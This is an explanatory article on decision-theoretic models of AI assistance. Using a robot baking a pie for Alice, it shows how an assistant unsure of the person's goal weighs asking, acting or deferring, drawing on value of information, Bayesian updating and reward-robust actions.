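# When an assistant that is unsure of its goal should ask, act or wait

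## An assistant that does not know what the person wants

In artificial intelligence and robotics, an assistant is a robot or program that tries to bring about what a person wants. It often starts without knowing exactly what that is, because people leave things out of their instructions and some of their preferences only start to matter once the work is under way. At each step of the task, the assistant can ask, act on what it already knows, or put off the question until the answer matters.

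Researchers treat this as a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that watches a person work towards a goal the assistant cannot see, and picks the action that helps most on average. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a second player who also makes choices.

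### A pie for Alice

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told the podcast TalkRL about a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. The robot does not know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry, and it cannot reach her at the office. The crust is the same for all three. The example comes from *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), a paper Shah wrote with colleagues.

Shah's story has no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to Alice wanting apple, 0.3 to blueberry and 0.2 to cherry. A pie with the right filling is worth 10 to Alice, and one with the wrong filling is worth 2 because she still gets a pie. Each question subtracts 1 for the trouble of answering it. Unlike in Shah's version, Alice can answer at any time unless the text says otherwise.

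The state is everything about the kitchen that matters to the task, such as whether there is dough in the dish and which filling is on top of it. An action changes the state, and the result sometimes depends partly on chance. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the robot tries to maximize the total over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. If the robot knew Alice's reward function, it would face an ordinary planning problem called a Markov decision process.

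The assistant has three candidate rewards, one for each filling the person might want, and a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to those rewards.

| Pie that the robot bakes | If Alice wants apple (0.5) | If she wants blueberry (0.3) | If she wants cherry (0.2) | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Blueberry | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Cherry | 2 | 2 | 10 | 3.6 |

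The last column weights each row by the belief: for apple, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when an assistant has no further chance to learn, its best policy (its rule for choosing actions) is the one that does best for this weighted average of the candidate rewards. So the spread of the belief matters only while more evidence can arrive.

The assistant can get its starting probabilities from past episodes. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, proposes another source. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can infer some of their preferences from the state of the room. For example, a kitchen with a full bowl of apples and no cherries is weak evidence that the person would prefer apple pie to cherry pie.

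The number of candidate goals can be small or enormous. In Fern and colleagues' examples, the candidates are the dishes a person might cook or the folders she might be looking for on a computer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) developed an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. Each possible house is a candidate, and there are more than 10^400 of them. As with the dough, some of the work, such as digging a foundation, requires very little knowledge of the plan, while the final decorations depend on its details.

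### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define their model as a game between a human and a robot. Both see the state, act, and receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter, θ, which is drawn at random at the start from a distribution both players know. Only the human sees θ. In the kitchen example, θ is the filling. The robot can base its actions on every state and action it has observed so far, but it does not observe the reward, so it cannot use the reward to learn what Alice likes. Laidlaw and colleagues use the name "assistance game" for both this model and the earlier one by Fern and colleagues.

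When a person and a robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person puts weight θ on paperclips and 1 − θ on staples. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by giving up 0.02 on her own turn to show the robot that she values the two almost equally. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a person who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

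The full game is hard to analyse because what the robot should do depends on how the person communicates, and how she should communicate depends on how the robot will interpret her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this circularity by imagining a coordinator who chooses both players' policies before the game begins. They prove that the coordinator faces a single-agent problem in which the number of hidden states is only the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. But this result assumes that someone can program the human as well as the robot, which they call infeasible in reality.

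### Fixing the person's behaviour

A simpler model is mostly enough for studying when the robot should ask. It assumes that Alice follows a fixed rule for what she says and does, given the state of the kitchen and the filling she wants. The rule may involve chance and need not be a good one. The robot can then treat Alice as part of its environment rather than as a second player. Fern and colleagues set up their model this way, and Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the same step turns an assistance game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state.

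The state of the new problem is a pair, the visible kitchen and the hidden θ. When the robot acts, the kitchen changes, Alice responds according to her rule, and the robot observes both the new kitchen and her response. θ never changes, and Alice's true reward function determines the reward. Fern and colleagues describe the result as a collection of ordinary decision problems that share the same states, with the assistant placed in one of them at the start and unable to observe which. In the pie example, the three kitchens look identical and differ only in what Alice wants, and so in how she tends to respond.

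The robot can decide whether to ask, act or wait without remembering its history, because the current kitchen and its current belief together contain everything relevant to the next action. The best next step is therefore the same after any two conversations that leave the same kitchen and the same probabilities. The problem is still hard in the worst case, even though the hidden part is small and never changes. Fern and colleagues proved that this is true even when actions have no random effects. Their worst cases are odd ones in which the person's behaviour reveals practically nothing until the episode is over, and practical methods rely on real tasks being easier.

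Assuming that θ stays fixed is reasonable for one pie but not for many. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the preference can change from round to round, as long as the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round.

### A question is one more action

In the POMDP, asking a question is an action, just like rolling dough. The two have different effects, but the robot compares them on the same scale.

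Rolling the dough changes the kitchen but not the robot's belief, provided Alice is not watching. Asking "which filling would you like?" reduces the reward by 1 and doesn't change the kitchen. The probability of each answer depends on θ, so the answer changes the robot's belief. The only benefit comes later, when the robot has better odds of picking the right filling. The model gives no separate reward for knowledge, so asking a question whose answer would not change any later action just reduces the reward by 1.

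Treating questions as actions also means that they have the same restrictions as other actions. A robot cannot question a person who is at the office, just as it cannot add a filling it does not have.

### What an answer does to the belief

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. For each candidate, it multiplies the old probability by the chance that Alice would give this answer if that candidate were the true one, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

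P(θ | answer) = P(answer | θ) × P(θ) / Σ P(answer | θ′) × P(θ′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates θ′.

If Alice always named the filling she wanted, a single answer would settle the matter. People misspeak, misread the question and answer in a hurry, so the robot needs a model of how answers go wrong. The most common one treats the person as noisily rational: she can give any of the answers, but the better an option is for her, the more often she picks it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it like this:

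P(answer | θ) = exp(β × r(answer; θ)) / Σ exp(β × r(answer′; θ))

The sum runs over the answers she could have given. A word such as "cherry" has no reward of its own, so r is the reward of what the robot would do on hearing it, which is to bake a cherry pie. The number β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time.

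If β = 0.25, the formula gives Alice a chance of about 0.787 of naming the filling she wants and about 0.107 of naming each of the others, because the right pie is worth 8 more than a wrong one. If she says "cherry", the products are 0.5 × 0.107 = 0.053 for apple, 0.3 × 0.107 = 0.032 for blueberry and 0.2 × 0.787 = 0.157 for cherry. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.22 for apple, 0.13 for blueberry and 0.65 for cherry. Cherry has gone from least likely to most likely, but the robot would still be wrong about a third of the time if it baked a cherry pie. If she had said "apple", the probability of apple would have risen from 0.5 to 0.88. An answer that agrees with the earlier belief leaves the robot surer than one that contradicts it, even though Alice is equally reliable in both cases.

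At β = 1, Alice would name a wrong filling less than once in a thousand times, and hearing "cherry" once would raise the robot's belief in cherry to about 0.999. The size of the reward gap matters as much as β. If a wrong pie were worth 9 instead of 2, Alice would name her favourite only 39% of the time at β = 0.25. The model therefore predicts careless answers when little is at stake, which seems broadly right for pie fillings. This helps the robot, because those mistakes also lose the least reward.

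Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from an assumption about people who settle for a good enough option, and they note that psychology and economics use it widely, so it is a sensible default. Someone still has to estimate or guess β, and a higher value is not always better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations in which a robot learned a reward from a demonstration on a grid, and varied how close to optimal the robot expected the demonstrator to be. The robot made the best choices later when this expectation was set to an intermediate level. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstration, while one that expected perfection could not distinguish between the many rewards for which the same path would have been perfect.

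The same word can therefore change the robot's belief a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the robot assumes Alice would have said if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls it a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in belief depends on the person's whole policy as well as on the action she took. If Alice always says "apple" because it is the first option on the list, the word carries no information. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by a likelihood, so a candidate that starts at zero stays there whatever the value of β. A robot that has never considered rhubarb will not arrive at it by asking Alice which of the three she prefers.

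The assistant can apply the rule to a person's actions as well as their answers. Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to demonstrations, to a hand that pushes a robot arm aside and to a person who switches the robot off, in each case by working out what else the person could have done. In the Minecraft study, the assistant sometimes built the walls one block too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest. The player had given a correction, which is unprompted feedback on something the assistant has done. On TalkRL, Shah describes a robot that sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl. One reason an assistant might hold back its questions is that it can get this kind of evidence without asking.

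### Ask, act or defer

In up-front elicitation, the assistant asks all its questions before the task, then acts on the reward it has learned. Much of active reward learning, in which a system chooses its own questions, works this way. Shah and colleagues compared up-front elicitation with assistance in their 2020 paper.

An assistant that can mix questions with work has three options. The robot can ask Alice now, which lowers its reward by 1, and then choose the filling with a better idea of what she wants. It can act on its current belief, which means making an apple pie if it is holding a jar of apples, for an expected reward of 6. Or it can defer the question by making the dough first and asking when it needs to choose the filling.

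In the POMDP, deferring is a plan rather than a separate action. The robot asks later, then uses apples if Alice says apple and cherries if she says cherry. It can commit to this plan without knowing which branch it will take. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an extreme case, in which the assistant is certain to learn the true reward after some delay but can learn nothing about it before then. It cannot ask during the delay and can only choose what to do in the meantime so that the answer will still be useful. The kitchen robot has more freedom because it can accept a penalty and ask whenever Alice is within reach. But if it starts on the filling too early, the wrong pie will already be in the oven when it learns what she wanted.

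## The value of asking before acting

Suppose the dough is ready and the robot has to choose a filling. It can ask Alice a question first or start baking, and baking ends the episode. Asking is better if, on average, the answer raises the reward by more than the question lowers it.

A robot that acts at once takes the action with the highest expected reward under its belief b:

V(b) = max_a Σ b(θ) × R(a, θ)

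R(a, θ) is the reward from action a when the true reward function is θ, and the sum is over the candidates. In the pie example, the best action is to bake an apple pie, and V(b) is 6.

### What full knowledge is worth

It helps to start with the best answer the robot could hope for. Howard (1967), in *Value of Information Lotteries*, imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity before a decision. The offer is worth the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it, a definition that Howard had introduced the year before. If the clairvoyant reveals everything that bears on the decision, the difference is the value of perfect information:

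VPI = Σ b(θ) × max_a R(a, θ) − V(b)

In the first term, the robot learns θ before picking the best action for it, while in V(b) it must pick one action for all the candidates. Both terms use the same probabilities because the robot cannot tell in advance what the clairvoyant will reveal. If the robot knew the filling, it would always earn 10, so full knowledge is worth 10 − 6 = 4.

No question about the filling can be worth more than the value of perfect information, so if asking would reduce the reward by more than that, the robot can act without considering what the answers might be. Suppose it has baked for Alice many times and now assigns a probability of 0.9 to apple and 0.05 to each of the other two fillings. An apple pie then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Full knowledge would add only 0.8, and asking a question subtracts 1, so the robot should bake the apple pie.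 It will be wrong one time in ten, but its average reward will still be higher than if it asked every time.

Howard considers a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. With no further information, its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to that, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the profit. The company is unsure about both quantities, but learning the rival bid is more useful because the company can then bid just below it, or stay out when the price is too low. Learning its own cost would only lead it to adjust its bid a little, to somewhere between 1 and 3/2.

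### What one question is worth

Most questions reveal less than a clairvoyant would. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, give a general method for valuing an experiment before anyone runs it. For each result the experiment might have, they work out which act would then be best and what its expected utility would be. They then average over the results, weighting each by its probability. If the experiment is a question q and the result is an answer y, this gives

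VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

where b_y is the belief that the robot would hold after hearing y. The net value of the question is VoI(q) − c, where c is its cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the same formulas for language-model agents and turn them into a rule: work out the net value of every question under consideration, ask the one with the highest net value if that is above zero, and otherwise act.

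If the robot asks "which filling?" and Alice always tells the truth, her answer is as good as a clairvoyant's. Asking gains 4, or 3 after subtracting the penalty for asking. Suppose instead that the robot can only ask "apple or not?" Half the time Alice says yes, and the robot earns 10. The other half she says no, which leaves a probability of 0.6 for blueberry and 0.4 for cherry. The robot then bakes a blueberry pie for an expected 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.8 = 8.4, so the question gains 2.4 before the penalty.

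Asking "Cherry or not?" gains less. The answer is yes with probability 0.2, and the robot then earns a reward of 10. A no leaves apple at 0.625 and blueberry at 0.375, so the robot bakes the apple pie it would have baked anyway, for an expected reward of 7. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6, a gain of 1.6. All the gain comes from the yes answer, because only a yes changes what the robot does.

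Since a right pie is worth 10 and any wrong one 2, the value of a question is 8 times the increase in the robot's chance of baking the right pie. "Apple or not?" raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.8, and "cherry or not?" raises it to 0.7. The same formula works for unreliable answers. If only 79% of Alice's answers name the filling she wants, as with β at 0.25, "which filling?" is worth about 2.3 instead of 4.

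The same arithmetic shows how sure the robot has to be before it should stop asking. If its most likely candidate has probability p, full knowledge is worth 8 × (1 − p), which is more than the penalty of 1 for asking as long as p is below 0.875. This threshold depends on how bad a wrong pie is. If a wrong pie were worth 9, full knowledge could never gain as much as 1, and the robot should not ask however unsure it was. If a wrong pie were worth −90, the robot should ask until it was 99% sure. Dong and colleagues therefore object to agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, because someone has to retune the level for each task and each penalty for asking.

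Subtracting c only makes sense if the loss from asking the question and the reward for the task are on the same scale. Raiffa and Schlaifer treat this as an assumption and explain when it is reasonable. A clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug might measure both the value of the final choice and the loss from further trials in patients cured. A manager can put a price on an administrative annoyance by working out how much she would pay to avoid it. Likewise, the 1 that the robot subtracts for a question means that Alice would give up a tenth of the value of the right pie to avoid answering.

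### Why a free answer cannot hurt on average

If asking a question carries no penalty and Alice answers truthfully, asking cannot lower the robot's expected reward, because the robot could always ignore the answer. Suppose it asks "apple or not?" and bakes an apple pie whatever she says. It still earns 6 on average, the same as without asking. The beliefs it might hold after the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, average out to the belief it started with, so the expected reward of any fixed action stays the same. A robot that uses the answer can do at least as well after every answer, and it does better on average if some possible answer would make it switch to a better action.

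Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove the result slightly differently. The expected reward of each action is a straight-line function of the belief. V(b) is the highest of these lines at each point, so it bends upwards, and the average of V over a set of beliefs is therefore at least V at the average belief (Jensen's inequality).

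The proof assumes that asking changes only what the robot knows. If the oven cools while Alice is thinking, or the shop sells its last cherries, the robot no longer has the same actions at the same rewards, and that loss must be subtracted from the benefit of asking. The proof also assumes that the robot has the right model of how Alice answers. Suppose she names a filling at random while the robot believes she always tells the truth. It will bake whatever she names and be right a third of the time, for an expected reward of about 4.7 instead of the 6 it would have earned without asking. A robot that knew her answers were random would have ignored them and lost nothing.

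Some assistants cannot list every possible action. A program that writes replies, for example, generates a few candidates and picks the best. After hearing an answer to a question, it might by chance generate worse candidates than before. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a bound for this case. Suppose rewards span a range D, and each candidate has a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best possible action. With K independent candidates, the expected shortfall is at most ε + (D − ε) × δ^K. If D = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 5.3 with one candidate and 0.8 with five. So with five candidates, an answer is sure to help on average if it would improve a perfect optimizer's expected reward by more than 0.8.

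A true answer can lead to a worse result on a particular occasion. When Howard's company learns the lowest rival bid, it bids just under it whenever that bid exceeds the company's expected cost. Its actual cost may exceed that bid, and with probability 1/16 it wins the contract and loses money. Without the information, it would have bid 5/4 and could not have made a loss. The information therefore doubles its expected profit but exposes it to a risk of loss. The formulas here ignore that risk because they compare averages. A decision-maker who dislikes risk would have to replace the reward with a utility that reflects this.

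### Information gain

Another way to choose questions is to measure how much they reduce uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) × log₂ b(θ)

Entropy is 0 when the robot is certain and largest when all the candidates are equally likely. The information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer lowers the entropy. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information someone gets from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

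Suppose that Alice also has a favourite napkin colour, red or blue, with equal probability, and that this task has no napkins in it.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected reward after the answer | Value | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which filling? | 1.49 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Apple or not? | 1.00 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Blueberry or not? | 0.88 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Cherry or not? | 0.72 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
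| Red or blue napkins? | 1.00 | 6 | 0 | −1 |

The napkin question yields a full bit of information but is worth nothing. A robot that maximized information gain would ask it before "cherry or not?", which is worth 1.6. Information gain and value can also rank questions differently when every question is relevant. "Apple or not?" yields more information than "blueberry or not?", but they are worth the same because each raises the chance of the right pie to 0.8.

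A question can also be valuable even when the answer provides little information. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Alice is allergic to almonds. Almonds in the crust would add 2 to her reward if she is not allergic and subtract 100 if she is. Without asking, the robot should leave them out, because adding them has an expected reward of 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.04. If it asks, it can add them in the 98% of cases where they are safe, for an expected gain of 1.96. The answer yields only 0.14 bits on average because the robot was already almost sure what she would say, but without it, the small remaining doubt would be enough to keep the almonds out.

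Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. Suppose the robot's reward were the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true candidate, instead of the value of a pie. Its expected reward would then be the negative entropy, and the formula for VoI(q) would give the information gain. Information gain therefore suits tasks where the aim is to know what Alice wants. In other tasks it is a rough guide, attractive mainly because the robot does not have to work out what it would do after each answer. It is also measured in bits, so someone must decide how much reward a bit is worth before the robot can subtract the reward it loses by asking.

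### Looking one question ahead

VoI(q) assumes that the robot will act as soon as it hears the answer, so it can understate how useful a question is. "Apple or not?" has a net value of 1.4 if the robot must bake straight afterwards. But if Alice says no, the robot could ask whether she wants blueberry or cherry, which would raise its expected reward from 6.8 to 10, minus 1 for asking. With that follow-up, it always bakes the right pie and asks 1.5 questions on average, so the net value of starting with "apple or not?" is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

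The mistake is harmless here because 1.4 is already enough to justify asking, but in other cases it stops the robot from asking at all. Suppose Alice wants the finished pie to go to a friend who lives at number 4 or number 6 on either Oak Street or Elm Street, and the four addresses are equally likely. Taking the pie to the right address is worth 10, taking it to a wrong one is worth 0, and leaving it in Alice's fridge is a safe option worth 6.

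With no questions, a guess at the address is worth 2.5, so the robot should put the pie in the fridge, which earns 6. Asking only for the street or only for the number leaves two possible addresses and makes a guess worth 5, so the fridge is still better. Either question alone therefore gains 0 and has a net value of −1. Asking both reveals the address and gains 4, or 2 after subtracting 1 for each question. A robot that looks only one question ahead rejects the first question and uses the fridge, so it earns 6 instead of 8.

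Howard's bidding example has a milder version of the same effect. Knowing the cost is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum. Two answers can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. "Apple or not?" and "blueberry or not?" are worth 2.4 each, but the pair can't be worth more than 4, because full knowledge is worth no more than that.

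The exact solution is to let the robot count on asking again. If V_n(b) is the best expected reward when at most n questions remain, and V_0(b) = V(b), then

V_n(b) = max { V(b), max_q [ Σ P(y | q) × V_{n−1}(b_y) − c ] }

The robot works backwards to value the delivery. Once it knows the street, asking for the number is worth 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the fridge is worth. Asking for the street first is therefore worth 9 − 1 = 8, which is still more than the fridge, so the robot asks for the street.

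Looking several questions ahead takes a lot of computation. With ten possible questions and three answers to each, the robot has to consider 30 question-and-answer combinations to look one question ahead, 900 to look two ahead and 27,000 to look three ahead. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both look only one question ahead, and the latter acknowledge that this makes their estimate short-sighted. When acting ends the episode, a robot that looks one question ahead may stop asking too soon, but it will not ask when it should have acted. If asking one question and then acting is better than acting now, the option to ask further questions can only add to the value of asking.

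A broader question sometimes avoids the problem. "What is the address?" gains 4, minus 1 for asking, so even the short-sighted rule selects it. But Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so that it can list the possible answers in advance. A yes-or-no question about a single address, such as "is it 4 Oak Street?", gains only 1, which the deduction for asking cancels out, so the pie still goes to the fridge under that rule.

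### Acting and waiting to be corrected

So far we have assumed that the robot's mistakes can't be corrected. Often, though, the person can see a mistake and have the robot fix it. Suppose Alice is in the kitchen when the robot takes the jar of apples off the shelf. If she wants cherry pie, she'll say so, and the robot can swap the jars. By reaching for the apples, the robot has in effect asked her whether she wants apple pie, and she only has to speak if the answer is no.

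Acting then has an information value of its own, which the robot should add to the reward it expects from the action. Say that Alice always corrects a wrong choice and that each correction costs k, including her trouble and whatever it takes to redo the work. If the robot's best guess is right with probability p, it pays k with probability 1 − p and ends up with the right pie either way. If it asks "which filling?" first, it pays c every time and also ends up with the right pie. So it should ask first only if

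c < (1 − p) × k

With p at 0.5 and c at 1, the robot should ask if k, the loss from a correction, is more than 2. For swapping a jar, k might be 0.5, so reaching for the apples without asking loses 0.25 on average and is better than asking. For baking a second pie, k might be 5, so the robot should ask before the first one goes into the oven. If p is 0.9, k would have to be more than 10 before asking first made sense. But Alice would rather eat the wrong pie, which loses her only 8, than have a correction that loses her more than 10. In general, the loss from a mistake is the smaller of k and the loss from leaving it alone. When k is above 8, the robot should ask if c < 8 × (1 − p), which is the rule for a robot that no one can correct.

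Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the general form of this comparison in REVOIR, their method for language-model assistants. The assistant asks only if the expected net reward from asking is higher than that from acting, counting the benefit of any later correction on both sides. They tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, first with conversations that ended at the assistant's answer and then with a user who could correct it. On a small language model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible, while every other method they compared needed more. A version that pursued information gain was slightly more accurate at its best setting (0.58 against 0.57), but it used 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

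Another language model played the user in that experiment, and its instructions were to correct any answer that missed what the user meant. Alice might not notice a mistake, or might decide to put up with it. If she corrects a wrong pie with probability r, the robot should ask first if

c < (1 − p) × [ r × k + (1 − r) × 8 ]

Suppose a correction costs 1, the same as a question, and the robot's guess is right half the time. Even then, acting first is better only if Alice corrects more than six in seven of the robot's mistakes. If she is at the office until the pie is done, she cannot correct any of them, so r is 0.

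## Actions that are right whatever the person wants

While Alice is at the office, the robot can still make the dough, which is the same for all three pies. Making the dough is a reward-robust action, meaning the robot can do it first without losing anything under any candidate reward. An assistant that can find such actions can start work right away and ask its questions later.

### Comparing the best plans

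The simplest test is to plan for each candidate separately. The robot assumes that Alice wants apple and lists every action that could begin a best plan for that reward. It does the same for blueberry and cherry, then looks for actions that appear on all three lists. Making the dough is on all three, while peeling apples is only on the first.

The simple test is easier to pass than a related one for whole plans. *REBA* (2015), which describes a reasoning system for robots, calls a plan "conformant" if it reaches the goal whatever state the robot is really in. By analogy, a conformant plan for Alice's pie would be a fixed list of steps that suits all three candidates. No such list exists, because it would have to name a filling. The simple test only requires the first step to suit every candidate, and later steps can depend on what Alice says. *SPA* (2020) describes a planner that produces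 plans of this kind for characters in a virtual world. The planner drafts a plan that may rely on facts the character does not know, then inserts a question or some exploring before the first step that uses each missing fact. For the pie, the plan could be to make the dough, ask Alice which filling she wants, and then add it.

Planning for every candidate takes a lot of work when there are many. *Planning for Contingencies* describes a planner called Cassandra that has to deliver a package without knowing where the package is or which car will be available. Cassandra plans from scratch for each car, even when it already has a good plan for the other, and in the worst case it needs a branch for every combination of unknowns. Three fillings, two kinds of crust and four possible dinner times would make 24 plans. The Minecraft assistant could only try a sample of its 10^400 possible houses.

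Bent and Van Hentenryck (2004), in *The Value of Consensus in Online Stochastic Scheduling*, use a sampled version of the test to decide which data packet a network should send next without knowing which packets will arrive later. Their consensus algorithm draws some possible futures, finds the best schedule for each, and sends the packet that comes first in the most schedules. A more thorough method scores every packet against every sampled future but needs a separate calculation for each packet. When there was time for only a few calculations, consensus did better. They also combined the two methods, using consensus to shortlist packets and then scoring only those.

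An assistant could sample candidate rewards in the same way, but a vote can miss a rare candidate that matters a lot. In the earlier example, Alice had a 2% chance of being allergic to almonds. Ten samples would all miss the allergy 82% of the time, and all ten plans would then put almonds in the crust.

### Where the test fails

The test can pick the wrong action even with a plan for every candidate. Suppose the robot can walk into a hallway and open either a green door or a white door. One door is worth 10 and the other 0, depending on what Alice wants, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The robot can instead stay in the kitchen and do something worth 9 in either case. Asking Alice a question subtracts 3.

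| Plan | If green is right | If white is right | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallway, then open green | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Hallway, then open white | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Hallway, ask, then open the right door | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the robot knew whether the green or the white door was right, its best plan would start with walking into the hallway either way, so walking there passes the test. But once it is in the hallway, the robot still doesn't know which door to open and can expect only 5 from guessing or 7 from asking, so it would have done better to stay in the kitchen.

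The test fails because it makes each plan as if the robot already knew the reward, so none of the plans includes the loss from finding out. If Alice were certain to tell the robot the right door as soon as it reached the hallway, without any loss of reward, the hallway would be worth 10 and the test would be correct. If the robot has to ask, and asking subtracts c from the reward, the hallway is worth 10 − c, which is better than the kitchen only if c is below 1.

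Wallace (2000), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describes a similar habit in operations research. Analysts solve a model using their best guesses and customarily regard the solution as fairly safe if it stays optimal over a wide range of values. This can mislead them when a later choice depends on the unknown value, as in the hallway example, where walking into the hallway is the best first move for every value but still a mistake.

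Van Hentenryck, Bent and Vergados criticize consensus for what they call elitism in *Online Stochastic Reservation Systems*. Only the best choice in each sampled future gets credit, so a choice that comes a close second every time gets none. The kitchen is an example, since it is only 1 short of the best under both candidates. Their regret algorithm also estimates how well the other choices would have turned out. It did better than consensus in their experiments on reservation problems, such as bookings for holiday centres.

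But that repair is not enough for the robot. The kitchen would score 9 + 9 = 18 and the hallway 10 + 10 = 20, because each score still assumes that the robot will open the right door. The assumption does less harm in a booking system, where requests arrive without anyone having to do anything to learn about them.

### A sound condition

A correct test has to compare plans that the robot could really carry out, including any questions. A plan π here says what to do first and what to do after each possible answer or event. Let U_θ(π) be its expected reward if θ is the true reward function, after subtracting the cost of any questions. An action a is reward-robust if, for every plan π that starts with some other action, there is a plan π′ that starts with a and satisfies

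U_θ(π′) ≥ U_θ(π) for every candidate θ.

The same π′ has to work for all the candidates because the robot does not know which one is true when it chooses, and the simple test leaves out this requirement.

An action that meets this condition can come first under any belief b. If the best plan π starts with another action, take the matching plan π′ and average over the candidates:

Σ b(θ) × U_θ(π′) ≥ Σ b(θ) × U_θ(π)

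Each term on the left is at least as large as the matching term on the right, so π′ is also a best plan, and it starts with a.

If time doesn't matter and Alice can answer whenever the robot asks, making the dough first meets the condition. Any plan that makes the dough later can be changed to make it first. The robot still asks the same questions, gets the same answers and bakes the same pie, so it earns the same reward whatever Alice wants. A plan that never makes dough produces no pie, and the robot can beat it under every candidate by making dough and baking any pie. The argument would fail if the dough dried out before the robot used it, or if it filled the only bowl and the robot needed that bowl for something else first.

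The proof doesn't use the probabilities, so the robot can make the dough before working out how likely each filling is or how useful any question would be. The proof holds only if the true reward is among the candidates.

Neither action in the hallway example meets the condition. The hallway fails because no plan that starts there earns 9 under both candidates. The kitchen fails because it earns only 9 if green is right, when opening the green door would earn 10. There may be no reward-robust action, in which case the assistant has to use its beliefs.

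Asking a question is right whatever the person wants if it takes no time and changes nothing else, because the robot can ignore the answer whichever candidate goal is correct.

The condition is also very nearly necessary. By the minimax theorem of game theory, any action that is a best first step under every belief must meet it, if plans can include tossing a coin. Suppose the kitchen were worth only 5 and the robot could not ask. Going into the hallway and opening the likelier door would earn at least 5 on average under any belief. Neither door earns 5 under both candidates, but tossing a coin to choose between them does so on average.

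*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a stricter comparison, in which one policy weakly totally dominates another if its lowest reward under any candidate is at least as high as the other's highest. The kitchen beats asking in the hallway by this standard, since 9 is more than 7. But the standard is too strict for choosing a first step. Two plans that both earn 9 if Alice wants apple and 7 if she wants cherry are equally good, yet neither weakly totally dominates the other.

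### Hedging actions

Staying in the kitchen is a hedging action, acceptable under both candidate goals but best under neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office-supplies example contains another. Suppose the person wants either only paperclips or only staples, with equal probability. Making 90 of one kind is then worth 90 or 0, for an average of 45, while making 50 of each is worth 50 for certain.

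Whether an action is a hedge depends on which goals the assistant considers possible. If the person might also value paperclips and staples equally, 50 of each is the best choice for that goal. It is the best choice whenever the person gives paperclips between 4/9 and 5/9 of the total weight.

A robot that plans for one candidate at a time will never find a hedge. LINDO's *Formulating SP in WB*, a set of teaching slides from a software company, warns that the best solution across all scenarios may not be the best for any single one. If the robot will learn nothing more, it can find the hedge by planning for the average of the candidate rewards. In the hallway example, each door is worth 5 on average and the kitchen is worth 9.

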